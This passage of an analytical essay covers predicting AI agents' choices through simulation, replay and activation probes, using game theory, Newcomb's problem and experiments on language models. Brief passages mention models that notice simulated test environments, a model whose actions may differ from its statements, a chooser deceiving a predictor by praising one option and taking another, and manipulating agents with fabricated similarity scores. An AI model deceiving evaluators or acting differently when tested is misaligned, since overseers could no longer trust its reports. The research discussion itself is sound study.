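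Bobble chooses d, however, and knows that Alice may simulate. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, Bobble defects 7% of the time, which makes simulating and trusting blindly equally good for Alice. She trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise, so Bobble expects $150,000/6 = $25,000 from defecting, the same as it gets by cooperating. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

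Without simulation, Alice walks out and both get nothing. The same outcome is still possible when Alice can simulate Bobble, because she has no reason to pay for a simulation if she expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time.

How often Alice simulates depends on Bobble's payoffs, not on the price of simulating. If the price fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times in six, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time.

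Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. Kovařík and colleagues describe two business partners, one of whom protects the profits with a four-letter password. If the other can simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first will refuse the partnership. In another game, simulation hurts the player who uses it. Without the ability to simulate, that player gets 2. If the player always simulates, the opponent can commit to an action to which the player's best reply gives the player only 1.

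The theory assumes that Alice tests the same AI that will later manage her money, and that the AI can't tell a simulation from reality. But Bobble might supply different code or change it afterwards, and some models notice when an environment is artificial, as GPT-6 Astra did in most of AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges.

### How private randomness weakens simulation

So far, Alice has learned exactly what the AI will do, as she would from an exact replay. If the AI makes random draws that she can't reproduce, she can learn at most how often it cooperates. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that simulation then becomes useless in games like this one.

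With the payoffs above, suppose Bobble has an AI that always cooperates. It could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust the AI after testing it, because her expected profit would be positive. The same reasoning lets Bobble lower the rate q until

25q − 100(1 − q) = 0

which gives q = 80%. Bobble then expects 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 150 = 50, twice what it gets from an honest AI. Alice's expected profit from trusting is zero, so she can never recover the $7,000. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and without simulation she walks out.

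Most deployed language models have private randomness of this kind, because an outsider can't reproduce the sampling. Alice would need about 60 independent reruns just to estimate a cooperation rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points. Bobble could solve the problem for both by agreeing to a fixed seed and giving Alice what she needs for an exact replay.

Simulation regains its value if Alice can choose how much to trust the AI. In a version by Kovařík and colleagues, full trust pays each side $20,000 if the AI cooperates and costs Alice $100,000 if it defects. Partial trust pays each side $10,000 if the AI cooperates and costs Alice $25,000 if it defects. Bobble prefers full trust, but Alice switches to partial trust if the cooperation rate falls below 75/85, or about 88%. This gives Bobble a reason to keep the rate there, where Alice's expected profit is about $5,900. If a simulation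 costs $2,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble uses the 88% version 92% of the time and an AI that always defects the other 8%. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating, and she gains about $3,400 on average.

Private randomness can also help. It would protect the business partner's password, because learning that someone picks passwords at random does not reveal the password.

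### When each side simulates the other

If both players can simulate each other, the calculation may never end. To predict B, A runs B's program, which runs A's program to predict A, which runs B's program again. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies this problem in games where each player submits a program that can read the other programs' code.

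A program could avoid simulating its opponent by comparing their code and cooperating only with exact copies of itself. But two slightly different versions of that program would fail to cooperate with each other. A program could instead look for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, but finding one may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network.

An earlier program by Oesterheld stops the regress by cooperating unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates unconditionally, and every level above copies it. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 1%.

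With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so every run starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new ones. If ε is below one half, this number is above 1 and the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes a maximum depth, and each program passes a shortened version to the programs it simulates, so every branch ends.

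A calculation that ends can still take a lot of compute. If three programs follow this method to a depth of ten without storing repeated results, one decision takes 4¹⁰ runs, or about a million. Storing the results would reduce this to about 30. For language-model agents, each of these runs would be a full model run with its own chain of thought.

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) replace the separate simulations with one that both agents watch. A single simulation would not help agents tempted to cheat each other in a one-off game. After watching it, they would know that they were in the real game and that their choices could no longer affect what the other had seen. The researchers therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that no further simulation starts.

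No agent can then tell whether it is real or simulated. There are 100 levels on average and only the top one is real, so an agent that cheats is probably in a simulation, where cheating only warns the agents above. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, as it can when people deal with each other repeatedly, and the researchers prove that the two situations are strategically equivalent. Unfair arrangements can be stable for the same reason, such as one in which an agent must accept being cheated in every tenth round.

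### When the chooser can compute the prediction

People usually imagine that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has more computing power than the agent. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the predictor has less computing power but understands how the agent reasons, and the agent has time to calculate the prediction before it chooses.

Once the agent has calculated whether the opaque box is full, it can see that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more either way, so an agent that reasons like this always takes both. The predictor can work this out without repeating the agent's calculation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't calculate the prediction might have taken only the opaque box and received $1 million.

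A real agent could compute a probe's prediction of its choice before choosing. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of an open-weight agent to the end of its prompt and applies a linear probe to the activations. An agent that has its own weights, its full prompt and the probe can do the same and read the score. If the probe's training data included agents that checked the score and then took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the probe could learn to predict that choice.

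abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that the agent should choose a policy before it calculates the prediction. A policy is a rule for how to act on whatever the agent learns later. At that early stage the agent doesn't know what the box holds, but it can see that a policy of taking one box would lead the predictor to fill it. It then follows the policy even after it has worked out the prediction. For this to succeed, the predictor must be able to work out which policy the agent chose.

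Timing the agent's choice of policy is difficult. If it chooses too early, its beliefs may be too crude for a sensible choice, and if it waits too long, it will already know the prediction. abramdemski calls the method a "dirty trick" and offers no principled way to find the right moment.

Greater predictive power can also be a disadvantage in other games. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game in which a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The AI can simulate the person perfectly, and the person knows this. The person writes 9, and the AI predicts this and writes 1, its best reply. The person wins $9 without being able to simulate the AI, because they only need to know that the AI will predict the 9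 and adjust to it.

### Predicting from similarity

Two agents that know they tend to make the same choices can also predict each other without a probe or a simulation. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting because a player who defects gets 1 more whatever the other player does. But two identical deterministic agents will make the same choice, so both do better by cooperating.

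*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) reports how nine language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to the other player. Each model made ten choices at every score. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its choices at a score of 80%, but went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

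The models' chains of thought help explain the score at which they switch to cooperating. Many treated the score s as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did. Defecting is then worth s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better only when s is above 75%. In most of their reasoning, the models tried to maximize their own payoff, and they very rarely tried to maximize the total for both players, so the cooperation does not seem to come from generosity.

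A high score is a good reason to cooperate only if it is evidence of what the other player will do in this game. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of ten tests, which ranged from moral dilemmas to coin tosses, but the source made little difference to most models. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B largely disregarded scores based on random coin tosses and dice, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when such a score was 100%.

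The researchers also had models rate how similar they were to other models. A model that could read another's answers and reasoning usually rated the two as highly similar, even on a test of expert knowledge where their answers often differed. When the models played using a similarity score based on how often their answers to that test agreed, they almost always defected and received an average payoff of 1.02. When they used their own ratings instead, the average was 1.62. Two models that both overestimate their similarity will both cooperate and both benefit, so the higher payoff does not show that the ratings were accurate.

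Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, agent software and instructions. Even then, their choices may differ if each samples its tokens independently, as in a rerun.

Kundu and colleagues also warn that someone could use fabricated scores to manipulate deployed agents. If a model cooperates when the score is high, an opponent that plans to defect would only have to convince it that the two are alike.

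## Newcomb's problem played with a language model

Philosophers have often dismissed Newcomb's problem as a situation nobody will ever face. Bermúdez rejected all the real-life examples others had proposed, and asked for a fully described case with a convincing explanation of how a rational chooser could come to believe that the predictor is accurate. Neal answers this challenge with scenarios for human participants, but a language model is easier to work with. Anyone can give it the same problem hundreds of times, and someone who has its weights can predict its choice with a probe or a copy.

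### Two demonstrations

Computerphile, a video channel about computer science, staged the problem with two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice, and the closed box would hold $50 if Sonnet predicted that Haiku would take only that box. Summify's *LLMs and Newcomb's Problem*, an automated summary of the video, describes one round. Haiku at first resisted treating the question as a real decision, but after some encouragement it took only the closed box, as Sonnet had predicted. The summary omits the number of trials and what Sonnet saw before predicting.

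One correct forecast is very weak evidence of skill if Haiku usually makes the same choice. If Haiku took one box 95% of the time, a predictor that always named one box would be right 95% of the time. The encouragement also became part of Haiku's input, so if Sonnet made its forecast without seeing it, the forecast was based on a different prompt from the one Haiku answered.

The stakes also change how accurate the predictor has to be for EDT to recommend taking only the closed box. With $50 in that box, the accuracy must be above one half plus the small prize divided by $100. This threshold is 51% for a small prize of $1 and 60% for $10, though Haiku had no way to spend the money.

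Alice Wanderland put a person in the predictor's place, with a language model as the chooser, in *Solving Newcomb's Paradox In Real Life*, which the LessWrong forum's topic page *Newcomb's Problem* lists under December 11, 2024. Playing the predictor convinced Wanderland that taking one box is correct, understandably, since a person in that role fills the box only for choosers who seem likely to leave the other one behind. That change of mind doesn't show how well a person can predict a model. Someone who chats with a model can go only by what it writes and by how similar models have behaved.

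### What models answer when asked

In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported nine models' answers to a single question, whether they would one-box or two-box, with web search turned off. All nine chose one box. Mistral Small first declined to have a preference, much as Haiku had, but chose one box when told it had to pick.

Philosophers are far more divided than models. In a 2020 survey, 31% accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards both. Among decision theorists, the figures were 20% and 73%. Readers of LessWrong favoured one box by 63% to 7% in 2013, so the models' training text contains plenty of arguments for it, but the author doubts that imitation fully explains the models' answers. Models also agree with one another on other questions that divide philosophers. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that David Freeborn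 gave the 2020 survey to a range of models and found that they "compress the disagreement space".

Seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all chose one box in an informal test in early 2026. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1 million. With a small prize of $1,000, one box is then the better choice under EDT only if the predictor is more than 99.95% accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to both boxes. Grok 4 assumed 99% accuracy and calculated that one box was worth about $990 and both about $1,010, but still chose one box.

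These tests mostly took one answer from each model, so they give little information about how often a model would answer differently. The nine models of 2025 all chose one box, but even if each had a 28% chance of choosing both, all nine would still choose one box in 5% of such tests. The prompt's wording also affects the answer. Claude Fable took both boxes under one test's default wording, but one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers.

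A model's actions might also differ from its statements, as happened when investigators asked Claude Mythos 5 about attacking a real person. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* raises the possibility of deliberate deceit, since a chooser facing a predictor that relies on its statements would gain by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. DeepSeek-R1's stated reason, "As an AI, I'm deterministic", was also doubtful, because a model's output is not deterministic when the service running it samples tokens at random.

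### Knowing the theories and preferring one

DTBench covers many more situations than Newcomb's original two-box problem. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can reason correctly about accurate predictions of its own behaviour and about dealings with copies of itself. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI. Another 130 questions are about the model's own attitudes and have no objectively correct answers.

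Models that do better on the first set tend to reject CDT's recommendations on the second. The correlation is about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established the cause. Better reasoning could lead models away from CDT, but Anthropic's newer models may also have learned more from LessWrong or from text influenced by it.

A model that scores low on CDT may follow functional decision theory (FDT) rather than EDT. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's simulation. FDT also favours taking one box, and it agrees with EDT on nearly every DTBench question. When asked which theory they prefer, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 answers.

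Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. In the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for that model, one of the benchmark's makers went through the 33 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not always give EDT's answer and found that 16 were confounded. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will produce an agent that leans towards CDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but that answer could instead reflect a view that assistants have no such duty. Counting a model's choices on Newcomb's problem is a better way to forecast what it will do there than using its DTBench score.

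Training can change these attitudes without anyone intending it. In a recent experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Both copies got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The researchers scored each attempt by how it would do on average against the other attempts at the same prompt, and reinforced those that scored above the average. If a share c of a large group cooperates, the average scores are

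cooperate: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

defect: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

whole group: c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c = c

Whenever the group is divided, defectors score above average and cooperators below it, so training pushes the model towards defecting even though a group of cooperators would earn more. After training, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favouring EDT to favouring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The researchers designed this artificial training to show the effect with few resources, so we can't infer from it how much ordinary training shifts a model. But the result does mean that a predictor tuned to one version of a model may be wrong about the next.

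### Why near-unanimity makes accuracy cheap

Suppose a model takes one box in 95% of runs. A predictor that always forecasts one box is then 95% accurate, without a probe, a copy of the model or any knowledge of the particular run. All its errors are on runs that take both boxes. Because the forecast is always one box, the opaque box is always full, so a run that takes one box earns $1,000,000 and a run that takes both earns $1,001,000.

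An operator could truthfully advertise this predictor as 95% accurate. A chooser that used 0.95 as R would calculate an expected value of $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both, so it would take one. But if it knew how the predictor worked, taking both would be the better choice even under EDT.

The relevant measure is a predictor's accuracy for each choice separately. The table compares four predictors of the same model, which takes one box with 95% probability on a single prompt. The figures for the probe are invented.

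| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall | Average for one box | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "one box" | 100% | 0% | 95% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Independent rerun | 95% | 5% | 90.5% | $950,000 | $951,000 |
| Probe during the reasoning | 90% | 60% | 88.5% | $900,000 | $401,000 |
| Exact replay | 100% | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

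The probe has the lowest overall accuracy, but it and the exact replay are the only predictors under which two-boxers receive less than one-boxers.

Measuring accuracy on the rare choice also takes many runs. If the probe correctly predicts 60% of two-boxing choices, estimating that figure to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 two-boxing runs. If the model two-boxes 5% of the time, the experimenter needs about 1,850 runs to collect them, compared with about 185 if the model split evenly.

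People are less uniform than models. When researchers told 100 online participants that an AI system had predicted their choice, 41 took one box and gave up a guaranteed dollar. Always predicting "both" would have been right only 59% of the time. (In a comparison group, where a random wheel filled the box, 26 of 100 took one box.)

### A probe that reads finished answers

*Activation Space Viewer* displays results from a search for the two theories in the activations of Qwen3-32B, an open model, with its chain of thought switched off. The data consist of 350 scenarios, each with an EDT-style answer and a CDT-style answer. Some scenarios are versions of Newcomb's problem, and others have the same structure in a different setting, such as medicine. A third group are controls like the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. The two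 theories agree about the controls, so a direction that specifically separates EDT from CDT should not respond to them.

The model read each scenario together with each answer. The project recorded the last token's residual stream, a vector of 5,120 numbers, at ten points in the network. It trained a logistic probe to tell CDT answers from EDT answers. It also subtracted the average CDT activation from the average EDT activation to get a vector v, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did for tool calls.

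The viewer places each activation x along this direction at x·v/‖v‖. According to the accompanying text, a scenario's position shows how far the model treats it in an EDT-like or CDT-like way. Claude Code generated both this text and the viewer's code.

That interpretation goes too far, because Qwen3-32B was given the answer to read. By the last token, its activations carry information about what the answer argued, regardless of what the model would have chosen. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the model represents the difference between two kinds of text. A classifier that looked for phrases about evidence and causes might do just as well.

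The length of v rises from 0.4 at the first layer to 145 at the last, then falls to 9.1 after the final rescaling step. The residual stream is a running sum that usually grows with depth, and differences of many kinds grow with it, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the model progressively amplifies the distinction, as the commentary says. Dividing the length of v at each layer by the spread within each style would give a fairer comparison.

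The project could still be a starting point for prediction. A follow-up experiment could remove the prepared answers, let Qwen3-32B choose, and test whether its activations at the end of the scenario vary along v with how often it takes one box. They may not, since general-purpose probes for evaluation awareness transferred poorly when Donnelly and colleagues used them to predict a model's own output.

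*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a set of questions on "one-box-tendency" that would need similar changes. The instructions tell the model to answer either as someone who trusts predictive systems and plans for the long term, or as someone who distrusts them and wants immediate rewards. A probe trained on the contrast between these two roles could learn to detect trust or patience, but a model can have both traits and still take both boxes. The questions might be useful without those instructions.

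### An experiment that would compare the methods

A fair comparison could use Qwen3-32B as the chooser, with chain of thought turned on and the server in deterministic mode so that the run can be replayed exactly. The model's instructions would be to earn as many points as possible, rather than money, since a model has little use for money.

Experimenters would first look for prompts on which the model sometimes one-boxes and sometimes two-boxes. They could vary the wording and the ratio of the two prizes; changing the ratio changed some models' answers in the 2026 test. They could also disguise the problem, because a model that recognises Newcomb's problem may repeat a familiar answer. They would run each candidate prompt perhaps 20 times and keep a set with a wide range of one-boxing rates, balanced around 50%. They would then discard those runs and measure the rates again with new ones,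 because some prompts will have looked evenly split by chance.

Each game would follow a strict order. The experimenters fix the prompt and the random seed, collect every forecast, record what is in the box, and only then let the chooser start to reason. Five predictors would forecast every game:

- a constant forecast of the more common choice
- a text-only classifier, to show what the activations add
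- a linear probe at the last token of the prompt
- an independent rerun with a different seed
- an exact replay with the same seed

The probe and the text classifier would be trained on completed games from other prompts, and their training data should contain no paraphrases of test prompts. The experimenter would choose at random whether the probe, the rerun or the replay determines what goes in the box. Every method would then be tested on the same choices, made in response to the same prompt.

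Bermúdez's demand applies here too, because the chooser needs good reason to believe the predictor's accuracy. The prompt should give the three methods' true average accuracy for each choice. But stating these figures may change what the model chooses, and so change the accuracy. The experimenters would have to run a pilot, insert the measured figures, and repeat until the stated figures match the measured ones.

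To calculate some expected results, suppose the model takes one box 80% of the time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the rest, and the prizes are $1,000,000 and $1,000.

| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Average for one box | Average for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "one box" | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Best possible forecast from the prompt | 80% | 80% | $800,000 | $201,000 |
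| Independent rerun | 68% | 68% | $680,000 | $321,000 |
| Exact replay | 100% | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A probe that had learned which choice the model tends to make on each prompt could therefore beat a full rerun while using a fraction of the compute. The majority of five reruns would be right about 77% of the time. The text classifier, like the probe, could be right at most 80% of the time. If the probe and the rerun forecast the same 400 games, one per test prompt, the difference between the probe's 80% and the rerun's 68% would be about 5.6 times its standard error.

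Experimenters should also play some prompts many times to check for mistakes. On a single prompt, the probe's accuracy when the model one-boxes and its accuracy when the model two-boxes must add up to 100%, apart from sampling error. The same is true of the rerun. If the probe's total is higher, the probe has probably read a token that the model had already sampled. If the exact replay is ever wrong, the server is not fully deterministic.

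The experimenters could also test how much the reasoning affects the choice by inserting an argument for the option that the model usually rejects on that prompt. If the model's choice rarely changed, that would help explain any success of the prompt-only probe. Cox and colleagues used a similar method when they replaced some models' chains of thought with incorrect, misleading ones.

In a second round, the experimenters could tell the model which method had been used to fill the box. To keep differences in accuracy from influencing the result, they could reverse a random fifth of the replay's forecasts, lowering its accuracy to 80%, the same as the best possible probe's. If the model still took one box more often against the replay than against the probe, it would be responding to the method of prediction itself.

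## Whether the method of prediction should change the agent's choice

A model that takes one box against a replay, but both boxes against an equally accurate probe, is making a mistake under EDT. It may be reasoning correctly under CDT or FDT, because in those theories the right choice can depend on why the prediction is accurate.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines EDT and CDT with structural equations, which state how each variable results from its causes. For a probe that reads only the prompt, the equations would be

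X := f(prompt)

S := g(X)

A := h(X, ε)

where X stands for the activations at the end of the prompt, S for the prediction, A for the choice and ε for the random draws during the reasoning. EDT compares values of E(U | A = a), the average payoff in cases where the agent happens to choose a. Those cases differ in X, so the choice carries information about S. CDT compares values of E(U(a)), the average payoff if someone reached in and set the choice to a, which would leave X and S as they were. The activations are a common cause of the prediction and the choice, and the two theories disagree about whether that gives the agent a reason to choose one way.

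### The case for ignoring the method

Under EDT, all that matters is how strongly the choice is evidence of the prediction. The best argument for this view is that if the predictor's accuracy is above the 0.5005 threshold, people who take one box leave with more money on average, whatever the mechanism. Ahmed and Price, whom Neal quotes, say that one-boxing "has a better average return". The taunt to two-boxers is "Why ain'cha rich?" An agent can also apply EDT without knowing how the predictor works, as long as it trusts the accuracy figures.

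Two-boxers respond by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether or not the million was there, so the chooser knows the advice without hearing it. The philosopher John Pollock argued similarly about a predictor that relies on a gene. Someone who took a genetic test would learn what the opaque box held, and would then take both boxes whatever the result. Pollock concluded that people who have not taken the test should also take both.

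Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that the test changes the problem, because the choice is a symptom of what the box holds but reveals nothing new once the test is done. He thinks Pollock's argument works only for someone who has already rejected EDT, since it depends on the assumption that what the choice reveals can change without affecting which choice is rational.

### Two boxes against a statistical predictor

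Neal sides with CDT but thinks the right choice depends on the method. A predictor that only sorts people into categories can be fairly accurate. Suppose 80% of participants are in a group where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a group where 55% do. A predictor that forecasts each group's more common choice is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one box for a random 14% of the first group, it is correct for 77% of each.

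A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky suggests that such figures are realistic. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal notes that these percentages are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people.

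Neal's argument for taking both boxes against such a predictor starts with the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke, even though smoking is evidence of the lesion.

Neal then describes an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem. The predictor makes one forecast for everybody, and puts the million in every opaque box if most people in the population take one box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which. If both are equally likely beforehand and you consider yourself typical, then after choosing one box you should believe that the box is full with probability

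0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

The probability that the box is empty, given that the agent takes both, is also R, so EDT recommends taking one box whenever R is above 0.5005. Yet every participant faces the same contents. If the boxes are full, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. If they are empty, two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing.

This is a hard case for EDT because the argument from average returns fails in it. One-boxers do better than two-boxers only when different populations are compared, never within the same population. The predictor is also familiar, since it always gives the same forecast. EDT recommends taking one box only because the chooser doesn't know what that forecast is.

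Neal argues that predicting an individual's choice from the categories they belong to has the same structure, but with more causes. For example, in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, the predictor might be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how one of these came to match your choice, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since that holds for every possible explanation, you should also take both when you don't know which one is true.

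This last step is less secure than the impersonal case. When forecasts differ between individuals, one-boxers do leave richer than two-boxers from the same town, so the argument from average returns applies again. Neal thinks this argument appeals to people because it is hard to picture so many causes at once. Someone who accepts EDT could agree that this explains its appeal to some people and still think the average return is what matters.

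### One box against a simulation

Neal reaches the opposite answer for a predictor that simulates the chooser's thoughts in detail. Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and that its experiences would feel the same as the chooser's. On that assumption, the chooser cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation.

In the simulation, the choice determines what the predictor puts in the real opaque box. Taking one box instead of both then gains the real participant $1,000,000, whatever that participant does later. If the chooser is real, taking one box loses $1,000. Let c be the probability that the chooser assigns to being the simulation. Under CDT, one box is better when

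c × 1,000,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

which means that c must be above 1/1,001. Neal sets c at one half, since there is one simulation and one real participant, and the expected gain from taking one box is then $499,500. FQxI's *Outside the Box* reports a stronger conclusion, that choosers should always assume they are the simulation, but a probability of 0.1% is enough.

EDT also recommends taking one box here. The gain under EDT is R × $999,000, because the chooser also counts what its choice reveals about the other version. At high accuracy, this is about twice the gain under CDT, where the chooser counts only what this version causes.

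The argument requires the simulation to care about the real participant's money. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from either choice, so the chooser should assume that it is real, and EDT and CDT would disagree as usual. Neal doubts that such selfishness makes sense, because people care about their future selves, who also differ from them, and the simulation thinks almost exactly as the participant does. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that makes the same argument, says that assuming the simulation cares about the real participant may be its weak point, but adds that a designer would probably want an artificial agent to have such concern. Instructions to maximise the points from the real game would give a model this concern.

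Some readers of that post objected that a theory in which the choice affects the prediction is no longer CDT, but the choice can do this without affecting the past. The predictor copies the chooser, the copy decides, the predictor fills the box, and then the original decides. The chooser doesn't know which of these two decisions it is making.

With an independent rerun, the recommended choice also depends on whether the agent knows which run it is. If it knows that it is the original and how often it takes one box, it learns nothing about the rerun from its choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. But if it might be the rerun, there is a 50% chance that its choice determines whether the box is filled. EDT and CDT then both value taking one box at $499,500 more than taking both, even though the two runs use separate random draws.

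### Replicas of people and of programs

The idea of predicting a choice with a replica is older than these arguments. In 1979 David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, called simulation the "potentially predictive process par excellence" and imagined an atom-for-atom duplicate of himself facing a duplicate of his predicament. He argued that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces a Newcomb problem in which the other player serves as a rough replica. The other player can be a poor replica, because EDT recommends cooperating whenever the average of the two accuracies exceeds 0.5005. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described replicas without asking whether the chooser might be one.

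Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks what would prevent such a prediction. A predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the chooser, because a program that runs for n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that runs for n² steps. Gathering the information is harder. Quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, and nobody knows whether a person's choices depend on details that fine. Programs on standard digital computers can be copied exactly, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them.

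A predictor may not need an exact copy. In the comments on an earlier blog post, Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, points out that it is enough to know the probability of each choice. In a version that Neal attributes to Aaronson, the predictor works out the probability p that the chooser will take one box, and then fills the opaque box with probability p. The chooser's average payoff is

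1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Suppose a predictor runs a language model once with fresh random draws and uses the result as its forecast. If the model takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. An agent that can set its own p should choose p = 1 according to EDT. CDT recommends p = 0 because it treats the chance of a full box as already fixed. The theories disagree even if the forecasts are right only half the time, as they are when p = 0.5.

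Neal treats choices made by AI programs as a separate problem. If a program decides in an artificial environment, a predictor can copy the program and its environment, run the copy on a faster computer and forecast the choice perfectly. But Neal doubts that the right choice for an AI is necessarily right for a person, because it is unclear whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or only one. The same question arises for a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors.

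Taking one box may pay more whether the two runs of the model are two beings or one. If they are two, the chooser should assign a probability of one half to being in each run, and taking one box wins as before. If they are one, the same decision determines both what is in the box and what the being takes, so it gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. This extension of Neal's argument assumes that the program cares about the real payout and that a language model can be uncertain about where it is.

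### When choosing at random is best

Against a single simulation, an agent does best by always taking one box. Neal shows that this changes when the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority. If every version takes one box with probability p, the majority does so with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant's average payoff is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p). This is highest at p ≈ 0.99983. The chooser should therefore take both boxes about once in 6,000 decisions. One dissenting simulation cannot change the majority, so the agent can take the extra $1,000 occasionally with very little risk of an empty box.

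The average gain over always taking one box is eight cents. The gain grows with the small prize, and if that prize were $100,000, the best p would be about 0.983 and the gain about $840. Neal is interested in the principle. Some arguments for taking one box assume that the real and simulated choosers must all do the same thing, but here they do better by sometimes differing.

Randomising helps only if the original and the replay use separate random draws. An exact replay uses the same draws as the original, so whenever the original takes both boxes, the replay did too, and the opaque box is already empty.

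### The case for asking what the predictor computes

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue for taking one box when the predictor simulates the agent, without assuming that the agent might itself be in the simulation. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. Two calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, because in their terms both results "subjunctively depend" on the same function. A predictor's accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. An agent that follows functional decision theory therefore compares the case where it and the model both output "one box" with the case where they both output "two boxes".

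The model can be imperfect and the agent partly random. Seeing 7336 on one calculator is good evidence of what the other shows, even if there is a small chance that either has malfunctioned. Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the same idea in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where all instances of a decision function vary together in the agent's hypothetical scenarios.

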